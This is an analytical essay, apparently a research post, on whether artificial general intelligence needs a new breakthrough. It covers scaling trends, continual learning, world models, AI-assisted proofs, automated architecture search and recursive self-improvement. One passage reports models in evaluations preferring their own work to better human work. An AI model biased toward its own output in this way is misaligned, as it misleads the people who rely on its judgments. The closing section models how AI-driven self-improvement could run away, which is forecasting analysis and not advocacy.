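Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view of intelligence. The transformer is a good candidate, though it didn't put its inventors far ahead of everyone else. Google's researchers published the design, other companies adopted it, and OpenAI built ChatGPT. Efficiency appeared to improve smoothly because developers kept adding computing power, which made the same idea more valuable. Recent models seem to get about 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. A smooth trend is therefore weak evidence that no single idea was decisive.

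The transformer might have caused a real jump if nobody had thought of it until 2023, when its discoverer could have gained a factor of several hundred on existing computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the related point that such an idea becomes more valuable the longer its discovery takes. But it also becomes harder to miss. Even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at the scale of 2026, so researchers would probably have found it by now. A shortage of computing power can also limit a breakthrough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to exploit them, so a leap in algorithms would stall until developers had more.

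The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from transformers with at most 29 million parameters, and a modest error in the LSTM's exponent would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, which may make the older design look worse than it is. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the model designs and text collections of 2019 with later ones. On a reading of their results that they call naive, most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data. Text collection and filtering improve mostly through many small steps, so if that reading is even partly right, it supports Hanson.

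*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a rough breakdown of why it now costs less to train a model as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Nanochat, a small language model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a roughly 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and software that uses the hardware well for 2.5. These factors are guesses, but they illustrate how four moderate improvements could multiply into a very large one without a new paradigm.

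Measures of training efficiency miss some important changes. In 2024, companies began to sell models trained to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this is worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several curves fitted to past results predicted unseen data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. This counts somewhat against the averaging argument, because one change of method sped up progress on several measures at once. But no company kept the method to itself for long, since competitors had their own reasoning models within months.

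### Would somebody have found a better paradigm already?

Another objection to a sudden breakthrough is economic. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to improve fairly continuously, argues that a much better kind of AI would exist in weaker versions first. Some of these would be the best product available for some customers, and the profits would pay for improvements. We should therefore see years of increasingly valuable products before a new paradigm reaches AGI. Christiano still gave a fast transition a 30 per cent chance, according to Byrnes's 2019 post.

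The transformer fits Christiano's argument, because a weaker but profitable version existed before it. Researchers added its central calculation, known as attention, to an older kind of translation network in 2014, and Google was using the combination in its translation service by 2016. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, then showed that attention worked without the older network.

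Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely depend on a sudden breakthrough that somebody could have made many years earlier. But he names some exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, whose thickest part is closer to the player's hands, and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. Suitcases and bats show that people can overlook a simple and valuable idea for decades. These examples are weaker evidence about AI, because few people were looking for a better suitcase, while companies now spend enormous sums looking for better AI. Byrnes could answer that most of the money goes into improving language models, so the search for other approaches is much smaller than it appears.

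He also replies more directly that any new kind of AI has to compete with language models, which already do a great deal. A half-finished version that would have amazed customers in 2015 might earn nothing today, so it could improve for years without attracting money or attention. That seems plausible for general office work but less so for robotics, where language models have been less successful and even a crude system that learned new physical tasks quickly would find buyers.

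Byrnes guesses that somebody could train a human-level system of the new kind on roughly one gaming graphics card, which makes Christiano's objection harder to answer. If Byrnes is right, thousands of researchers have had enough hardware for years, so the idea itself must be very hard to find. He can't explain why it is still missing by saying that it becomes useful only at a very large scale and that nobody could have noticed its value until recently.

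Byrnes and Christiano both think that once researchers have settled on an approach, they quickly get close to the best performance it allows with the available data and hardware. Byrnes finds some support for this in the history of language models, where he thinks improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to perhaps a factor of ten. He infers that a new paradigm would also mature quickly, though he calls the analogy weak evidence. Christiano's argument is about the earlier period, when a new approach is still crude but somebody can already make money from it.

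Even if Christiano is right about the early products, people may not recognise them as a warning. In the 1990s, more than a decade before AlexNet, banks used neural networks to read handwritten cheques. These were weaker, profitable versions of the technology behind today's AI, but hardly anybody outside a small group of researchers thought they were a step towards general intelligence.

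## Do the AI systems of 2026 still lack a breakthrough?

Today's language models may be an early version of AGI, as the cheque readers of the 1990s were an early version of today's AI, but that wouldn't settle how much has to change. To get from the cheque readers to ChatGPT, researchers needed far more computing power and data, and new ideas such as the transformer. People who build AI disagree about whether language models also need new ideas, and since 2024 several prominent researchers have left large laboratories to look for them.

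### Scaling, additions or a new paradigm

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thinks that scaling and engineering are enough to reach AGI. He told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about how far text models can go is over and that "it is going to go to AGI". By then, OpenAI had given up video generation to concentrate on its language models. Fried (2026) reports, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came out of the company's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 graphics processors.

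Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks that AI models no longer lack intelligence. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) describes a November 2026 post in which he wrote that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By December 2024, models had begun to solve the hardest problems in an American school mathematics contest. Wang thinks these problems demand more thought than most people's jobs ever do, so he concludes that something other than intelligence must have kept models from doing those jobs. He also points to their rapid progress in coding and computer security since then. His argument assumes that what people find hard is also hard for machines, but a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any accountant and still can't do an accountant's job.

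Supporters of scaling also expect resources to keep growing. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, estimate that every year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend 2.5 times as many dollars on it, and better algorithms get three times as much out of it. Together that makes

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11,

which they round down to a tenfold increase a year, or a thousandfold in three years. If the exponent *b* in the scaling curve is 0.05, a thousandfold increase multiplies the error by 1,000^(−0.05) ≈ 0.71. The reducible error in predicting text would fall by 29 per cent, and nobody can calculate what that would add to a model's other abilities. Genewein and colleagues think the current paradigm might equally well reach its limits by the end of the decade. Developers may also run out of text. Sarma and colleagues cite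 an estimate that they will exhaust the public stock of good human writing between 2026 and 2032, though models can now generate some of their own training material.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI probably requires "one or two more big breakthroughs", perhaps in continual learning, memory or long-term planning. He is sure that large models will be a key component of AGI, but unsure whether they will be the whole of it. By October he expected AGI in two to three years and saw no insurmountable obstacle, according to a Chinese news report by 澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). So someone can believe that AGI needs new discoveries and still expect it soon, if they think the laboratories will make those discoveries quickly.

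Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, argues in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2026) that a language model contains most of the patterns that intelligence needs, but without guidance it produces the most common ones. He proposes adding a coordination layer that would choose which patterns apply, check that the reasoning supports the answer, keep a record of earlier commitments and decide when to stop.

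Yann LeCun, who developed the image-recognition networks that phone cameras still use, told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). He has left Meta after 12 years and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), called language models a dead end because they learn from what people have written and not from the consequences of their own actions. Yet supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge.

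Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Patel later that year that current methods would keep improving but fall short because models generalise much worse than people. His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), studies neglected aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. François Chollet left Google in 2024 and co-founded Ndea, which tries to combine neural networks with a search for short programs that fit a few examples.

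The Insider describes a wave of such "neolabs", which pursue ideas they think the big developers have missed. SSI has raised about $7 billion, while Sarma and colleagues put the AI infrastructure spending of four large technology companies at more than $300 billion a year. Byrnes's suspicion that most of the search is aimed at improving language models still seems right, though the search for alternatives is no longer tiny.

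For a 2025 panel report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. Of those who answered, 76 per cent said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. This supports LeCun less than it seems to, because Hassabis also thinks scaling probably needs help and could have given the same answer. The 76 per cent may include many people who expect AGI to be a language model with one or two extra parts. It is also unclear whether "current AI approaches" included reasoning models, since the report came out only six months after OpenAI released its first one.

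In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) argues that no single advance could produce AGI. Bakshi lists 23 requirements, such as symbols that connect to things in the world and the ability to take part in institutions. They belong to different levels of description, including computation, evolution, law and economics, so in Bakshi's view progress on one isn't progress on the others. But one mechanism can meet requirements at several levels, as when learning to predict text taught language models about both grammar and law. We therefore can't work out how many ideas are missing by counting the abilities that AI systems lack.

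### Continual learning

A person gets better at a new job over months, but a language model mostly doesn't, because its developers fix its parameters before they release it. Hassabis calls such models "frozen", Sharma reports in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. Anything a model learns later has to fit into its *context window*, the text it can process at once, or into notes it can look up.

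Developers could keep training the model while it works, but this can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task changes parameters that old skills also depend on and the network loses those skills. Longer context windows avoid this problem but require much more computation. An employee who reads and hears 50,000 words a day would take in 12.5 million words over 250 working days, or about 17 million tokens, the text fragments that a model processes. A standard transformer compares pairs of tokens, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so 17 million tokens make 17² = 289 times as many pairs as one million. Hassabis would prefer a system that stores only what is important, as he thinks the brain does.

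To test for continual learning, we could give a system a job for six months and then compare it with a fresh copy that has the same notes. If the experienced system did much better and had kept its old skills, it would have the ability Hassabis has in mind.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar with game-like environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 per cent. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that six months later Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, which erases the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9 per cent on an adapted setup that lets it keep that reasoning. Since the model was the same both times, much of its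 remaining difficulty came from a lack of memory, which engineers could supply without a new idea. However, its parameters stayed fixed throughout, and the games are much shorter than a career.

SSI may have gone further. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) relayed unconfirmed reports of an SSI model that updates its parameters as it reads. If such a model worked without forgetting what it had already learned, it would be the clearest case yet of one laboratory supplying a missing ability with one idea.

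### Learning from few examples

LeCun wrote in November 2026 that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while car makers have billions of hours of driving data and still can't build a car that drives itself anywhere. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a user's reply that the 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training. Another user pointed out that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers.

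LeCun's own figures support that first reply. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports his comparison of a language model with a four-year-old. A model might train on 20 trillion fragments of text at about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

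LeCun concludes that text alone is too limited a source for learning about the world. But by this count the child has had nearly twice as much data as the model, so we can't also say the child learns from very little. The machine compares much worse if we count only language, because a child may hear 100 million words by the age of twelve, while the model's 20 trillion fragments correspond to about 15 trillion words, or 150,000 times as many.

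Learning something new from a few examples, given a rich background, is a separate ability, and language models already have some of it. Chang gave models two examples in which a minus sign meant addition, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7. Every leading model he tested then answered 11 to 8 − 3. When the examples fitted more than one rule, the models disagreed, and some answered 23 to 15 − 8 while others answered 70. The number of examples needed depends heavily on the background. Three or four labelled pictures are enough for a familiar kind of animal, but ten may be too few for a rare one.

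Chollet has argued since 2019 that intelligence consists of this efficiency, so we should measure how little experience a system needs to learn a new skill and ignore how many skills it already has. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to measuring that, and on its adapted setup Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. This result makes it hard to maintain that language models can learn only from enormous numbers of examples. They may still need that many in the physical world, where developers have much less background data to give them.

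### World models

A *world model* predicts how a situation will change, including how it will respond to an action. If *s* is the current state and *a* is an action, it computes the next state,

*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*).

A system with a good *f* can plan by trying out actions in the model before taking any. LeCun thinks people and animals do this all the time, but that language models, which produce text one fragment at a time, can't do it properly.

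His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One network summarizes each scene in a video as a short list of numbers, and another predicts the next scene's summary from the current one. Because JEPA doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore how leaves will flutter and keep the fact that a car is approaching. The training has to force the summaries to differ, because if the first network gave every scene the same summary, the predictions would be perfect but useless.

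LeCun has underestimated language models on this point before. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly by the following year. An experiment published in 2022 by Kenneth Li and colleagues suggests how they might do it. The researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello and never showed it a board, but they could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. So a system that only predicts sequences can acquire a world model, at least of a small and orderly world.

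A robot that learned a new chore in an unfamiliar house after a few attempts would have the kind of world model LeCun wants. He says no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. In 2025, while he was still at Meta, researchers there trained a JEPA system on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The system could pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen before, which is promising but far short of what an eight-year-old can do. Hassabis expects large models that understand vision to bring significant advances in robotics within two to three years, so we can't infer from the failure of today's robots which approach will succeed.

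### Forming new concepts

Some problems become easy only after somebody finds a new way to describe them. Einstein explained gravity by describing space and time as curved, a description that no amount of calculation in Newton's terms would have produced. Finding such a description is close to what Deutsch means by creating explanations. Hassabis thinks that finding the right question is much harder than answering it and separates great scientists from good ones, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

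He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This test is useful because the answer can't be in the training data. But a failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use today, and the system might fail only because it was poorly trained.

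The most striking recent evidence is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler problem, and he credits Claude with dozens of later steps that left him in awe. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that an AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it, and says he has heard of no new concepts in the proof. His better argument is that Alpöge and Claude could check their work by computer, with the help of two million lines of mathematics that other people had already formalised. Biology and business have nothing comparable. This difference limits what we can infer from the proof about other fields, but it doesn't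 show that Claude only recombined old ideas in this one.

### What test results can settle

Tests of paid work show both fast progress and a large remaining gap. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the company's previous model. No publicly known change of paradigm came between the two results, so the improvement counts in favour of the view that scaling and engineering will close the gap.

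Epoch AI got a less flattering result the same month, when it gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded them by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, although the two were almost level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. If models with similar benchmark scores can perform so differently at real work, a rise in those scores isn't an exact measure of how much closer a system has come to doing that work.

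Benchmarks mislead for other reasons too. Test questions can leak into the training data, and developers can train for a test without improving the ability it is meant to measure. ARC Prize says that Astra's score doesn't prove AGI, because the test's environments are closed and follow fixed rules.

How far a result should move a critic depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose a critic is 75 per cent confident that present systems lack something essential. If they do lack it, the critic gives them a 10 per cent chance of passing a certain test by 2026, and otherwise a 60 per cent chance. Then the systems pass. The odds that something is missing change from 3 to 1 to

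3 × 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.5,

and the critic's confidence should fall from 75 to 33 per cent. A critic who had thought developers might pass the test by training for it, and so gave a 50 per cent chance even if something was missing, would fall only to 71 per cent. Both critics can be reasonable. But somebody who named a barrier as decisive can't adopt the second calculation after the barrier has fallen.

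Chollet has handled this better than most. He designed the first ARC test in 2019 to resist memorisation, and when OpenAI's o3 did well on it in December 2024, he wrote that people needed to update their intuitions about AI. He also said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, which gives him a principled reason to keep producing new tests. AI systems took five years to do well on the first test. They took about six months on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup, and Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent on the standard setup by November.

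LeCun has changed his examples from pushed tables to cars and household robots without becoming much less confident. The new examples are fair, but his record should make us less sure that language models can't reach artificial general intelligence. Forecasters also have to revise their views. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

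Sarma and colleagues suggest watching the first training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Benchmark scores will probably rise whether or not current systems lack a key idea, so it is more informative to check whether the new models also improve at unfamiliar problems, working out causes, and long tasks with many steps. If those abilities stopped improving despite the extra computing power, the case for a missing idea would be much stronger.

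### Has AGI already arrived?

Brockman says he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, though he leaves users to judge whether Astra qualifies. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term once had legal force in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft but no longer does, so OpenAI can use it more freely. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived. Marcus complained that Huang had given no evidence or definition, and said that Astra met only one or two points of Marcus's own ten-point definition, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Business Today, 2026).

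OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Current systems come close to this but don't clearly meet it. Astra completes 72.6 per cent of the tasks in a test of operating a computer, but only 41.4 per cent in a test of automating whole workflows. Fable 5.2 matches professionals on fewer than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which leaves out nursing, construction and everything else that people can't do remotely. Someone who counts only tasks that take an hour or two at a computer could reasonably say that AI has passed the threshold.

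People can agree about what Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they define the term differently. Hassabis's definition requires all the cognitive abilities that people have, so a system that can't learn on the job doesn't qualify. Deutsch's excludes anything that doesn't create explanations. But someone who in 2012 had asked only for a machine that could converse, translate, write software and pass professional exams would have to say that AGI arrived some time ago.

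The choice of definition also affects how much warning to expect from a breakthrough. If language models are the right foundation and lack only continual learning, whoever discovers it could add it to a system that already writes software and runs in data centres around the world, and the effects might follow within months. If LeCun is right, the new system would understand physical settings such as kitchens but would still have to learn law and programming, so other people would probably have longer to notice.

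## Could AI find the missing design itself?

Most of the older arguments assume that a person will find the missing idea. AI companies now hand much of their own research to AI models, so a model might find it instead. The discovery could then come sooner, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Models would help less if they can only improve designs that people have already thought of, and most of their work on AI so far has been of that kind.

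### How automated architecture search works

Programs have searched for better neural networks for about a decade. In the early method, called *neural architecture search*, people listed the possible parts and a program tried combinations of them. It could find the best combination, but not a design that needed a part missing from the list. Newer systems have a language model write the code for any design it can describe.

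Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe such a system, ASI-Arch, which looked for better forms of *linear attention*. In a standard transformer, doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it after each token, so the work only doubles, but the memory can't hold everything. ASI-Arch started from a design called DeltaNet, whose memory is a table of numbers, *S*. Each token supplies some information *v* and a key *k* to file it under, and DeltaNet replaces *S* with

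*S* + β(*v* − *Sk*)*k*ᵀ.

Here *Sk* is what the memory currently returns for that key, and β sets how strongly to correct it. If the memory already returns the right information, it stays the same.

ASI-Arch repeats the following cycle.

1. A language model receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top fifty, and relevant notes from a collection based on about 100 research papers. It proposes a new design, explains the reasoning and writes the code.
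2. Automatic checks reject proposals that closely resemble earlier ones or contain mistakes, such as letting the network see the text it is supposed to predict.
3. The system trains a small version, with 20 million parameters, on a billion tokens. If the code crashes, a model reads the error message and repairs it.
4. The design gets a score. A third of it depends on training error, a third on test results, and a third on a language model's opinion of the design's novelty, elegance and efficiency.
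5. Another model compares the result with those of similar designs, tries to work out which change helped, and stores the lesson for later proposals.

The system ran 1,773 of these experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them with 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained the top five with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The project took about 20,000 hours of GPU (graphics processor) time. The small experiments used half of that, five to six hours each.

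The best design averaged 52.01 per cent on 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet. That gain of 0.97 points is nearly three times the 0.34-point gain of Mamba2, which human researchers designed. But most of it came from the eight tests that ASI-Arch had used to choose among designs. The best design gained 1.52 points on those tests and only 0.25 on the six new ones. The five finalists also trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet, so part of the improvement required extra computing time.

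### Refinement within a known family

ASI-Arch's designs are all forms of linear attention. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where the ideas came from. It attributed 48.6 per cent of the ideas in the 105 best designs to published papers, 44.8 per cent to lessons from earlier experiments and 6.6 per cent to original thinking. The strongest designs were useful refinements that mostly sent information along several paths and added gates to control how much each path contributed. When the system turned its lessons into general rules and applied them to three other efficient architectures, all three improved, one by 2.05 points.

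The way the system screened designs made it very unlikely to find anything more radical. It discarded any design whose training error was more than 10 per cent below DeltaNet's, because such a result probably means that the network has access to the answers. This precaution is sensible, but it would also discard a real breakthrough of that size. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, but the system tested small models first, so it would have rejected a design that started slightly behind DeltaNet and improved faster with size.

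Later systems still look for new architectures within linear attention. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) also applies the method to training data and training algorithms, and *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) uses a team of AI researchers. Linear attention suits automation because small models take little compute to train and can be compared by score. If Deutsch is right that test scores can't show whether a program is getting closer to being an AGI, this kind of search would have nothing to guide it towards the idea he thinks is missing.

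### How much AI research can models do?

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

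| Type of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes that researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so some of the rise since March may come from better choices. It also reports who had the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, those who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea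 was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These accounts rest on researchers' recollections, but they suggest that models have started to contribute to the design of their successors.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments. To separate this skill from programming, the researchers had each model describe its experiments in words, while a second AI, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included selecting training data and modelling human preferences, and each attempt could use 40 hours on one GPU. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needed 20, the model's *compute multiplier* was 40/20 = 2.

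Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and they now reach a good solution much sooner than they used to. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

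Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 AI submissions by whether they tuned a standard method, combined known methods, modified a known component or invented a new one. None counted as an invention, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. Epoch AI likewise found that models reused existing ideas in its research tasks. However, none of the human experts' submissions in TasteVal counted as inventions either, so this test doesn't show that models are less inventive than people. Even the transformer might not have qualified, since its inventors built it around attention, which already existed. A model that is good at modifying and recombining known parts could therefore make a discovery as big as the transformer.

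Models do worse when nobody tells them how to measure success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by a team based at Princeton, describes a harder test, in which the team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of resources and six days. The researchers who had written those papers judged the agents' versions and rejected both. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents had soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. The test covered only two cases, and the judges knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, a habit of giving up early would be a serious handicap in the search for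 a new paradigm, since neural networks disappointed people for decades before they worked well.

### Evidence from mathematics

Mathematics offers the best evidence that AI can find ideas people have missed. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was one of many results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months during a wave of AI results, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

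djbinder found no evidence that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can take more patience than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A counterexample can also require a new idea. In July 2026, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he was impressed by an AI disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ord was impressed because the disproof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related.

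But Ord thinks it takes more creativity to invent a new branch of mathematics than to prove a difficult theorem. Before Claude Shannon created information theory, nobody could state a conjecture about how much information a noisy channel can carry, because mathematicians lacked the concepts. Hardly anyone asked about four-dimensional cubes or curved spaces until the nineteenth century, though geometry was thousands of years old. Ord said AI had not shown it could raise new questions like these, but that it might soon. The later results don't refute him, because djbinder counted problems that people had already posed.

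Whether this limitation matters for AGI depends on what is missing. If it is continual learning, people can already state the problem precisely, as they can with open conjectures, on which AI has recently done very well. If Deutsch is right that nobody yet understands what general intelligence is, the missing idea is more like information theory before Shannon, and the proofs are much weaker evidence that AI could find it.

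### Testing a design without a proof checker

AI researchers also can't check a new design as easily as mathematicians can check a proof. Alpöge and Claude wrote their 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release. A model working in Lean can easily find its mistakes and try again. But researchers have to train a new architecture to test it, and success in a small model doesn't guarantee success in a large one.

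The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The largest tests of ASI-Arch's designs therefore took about

(1.3 billion / 20 million) × (15 billion / 1 billion) = 65 × 15 = 975

times as much as the smallest. Even those were tiny by commercial standards. If a training run on 100,000 GPUs, roughly the scale of GPT-6 Astra's, lasted 90 days, it would take 216 million GPU hours, more than 10,000 times what the whole ASI-Arch project used. Nobody can try out thousands of designs at that scale.

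Small tests also produce false successes. If all 1,773 designs had been equally good and their scores had varied only by chance, the luckiest would still have scored about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. Researchers can identify such flukes by testing the winners again, as Xu and colleagues did, but every repetition takes more computing time.

These costs would matter less for a large breakthrough, which might be obvious even in a small model, as the transformer's advantage was. If Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train his new kind of AI, AI researchers could test the idea very cheaply. Models may also learn to predict results without running the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and the best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation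 allows.

Cheap tests don't guarantee good ideas, though. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, let six models spend up to $10,000 per attempt on improving a recent record. The best two made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, and the contest's maintainer thought many of the suggestions were not very original. The cost of testing clearly wasn't the only thing limiting these models, although companies have released much stronger ones since.

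### Would self-improvement run away?

If AI can find better designs, the resulting systems might find better ones still. This process is called *recursive self-improvement*. Suppose that AI's ability takes a time *T* to double, and that each further doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total time for all the doublings is

*T*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *T*/(1 − *r*).

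With *T* = 1 year and *r* = 0.8, ability would in theory become infinite within five years. In practice some limit would stop it first, but progress could be explosive before then. If *r* is 1 or more, the total time has no upper bound, so ability never becomes infinite in a finite time. Better AI researchers lower *r*, while new ideas becoming harder to find raises it.

Ord thinks an explosion is possible but unlikely. In his view, much depends on whether progress comes mainly from *hill climbing*, which means making small changes to existing designs and keeping whatever helps, or from rare creative ideas such as connectionism, the proposal to build intelligence from networks of simple units. He thinks current models may manage hill climbing but have not shown that they can produce such ideas. If AGI needs one, faster hill climbing would use up the improvements the present design allows,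 and progress would then slow.

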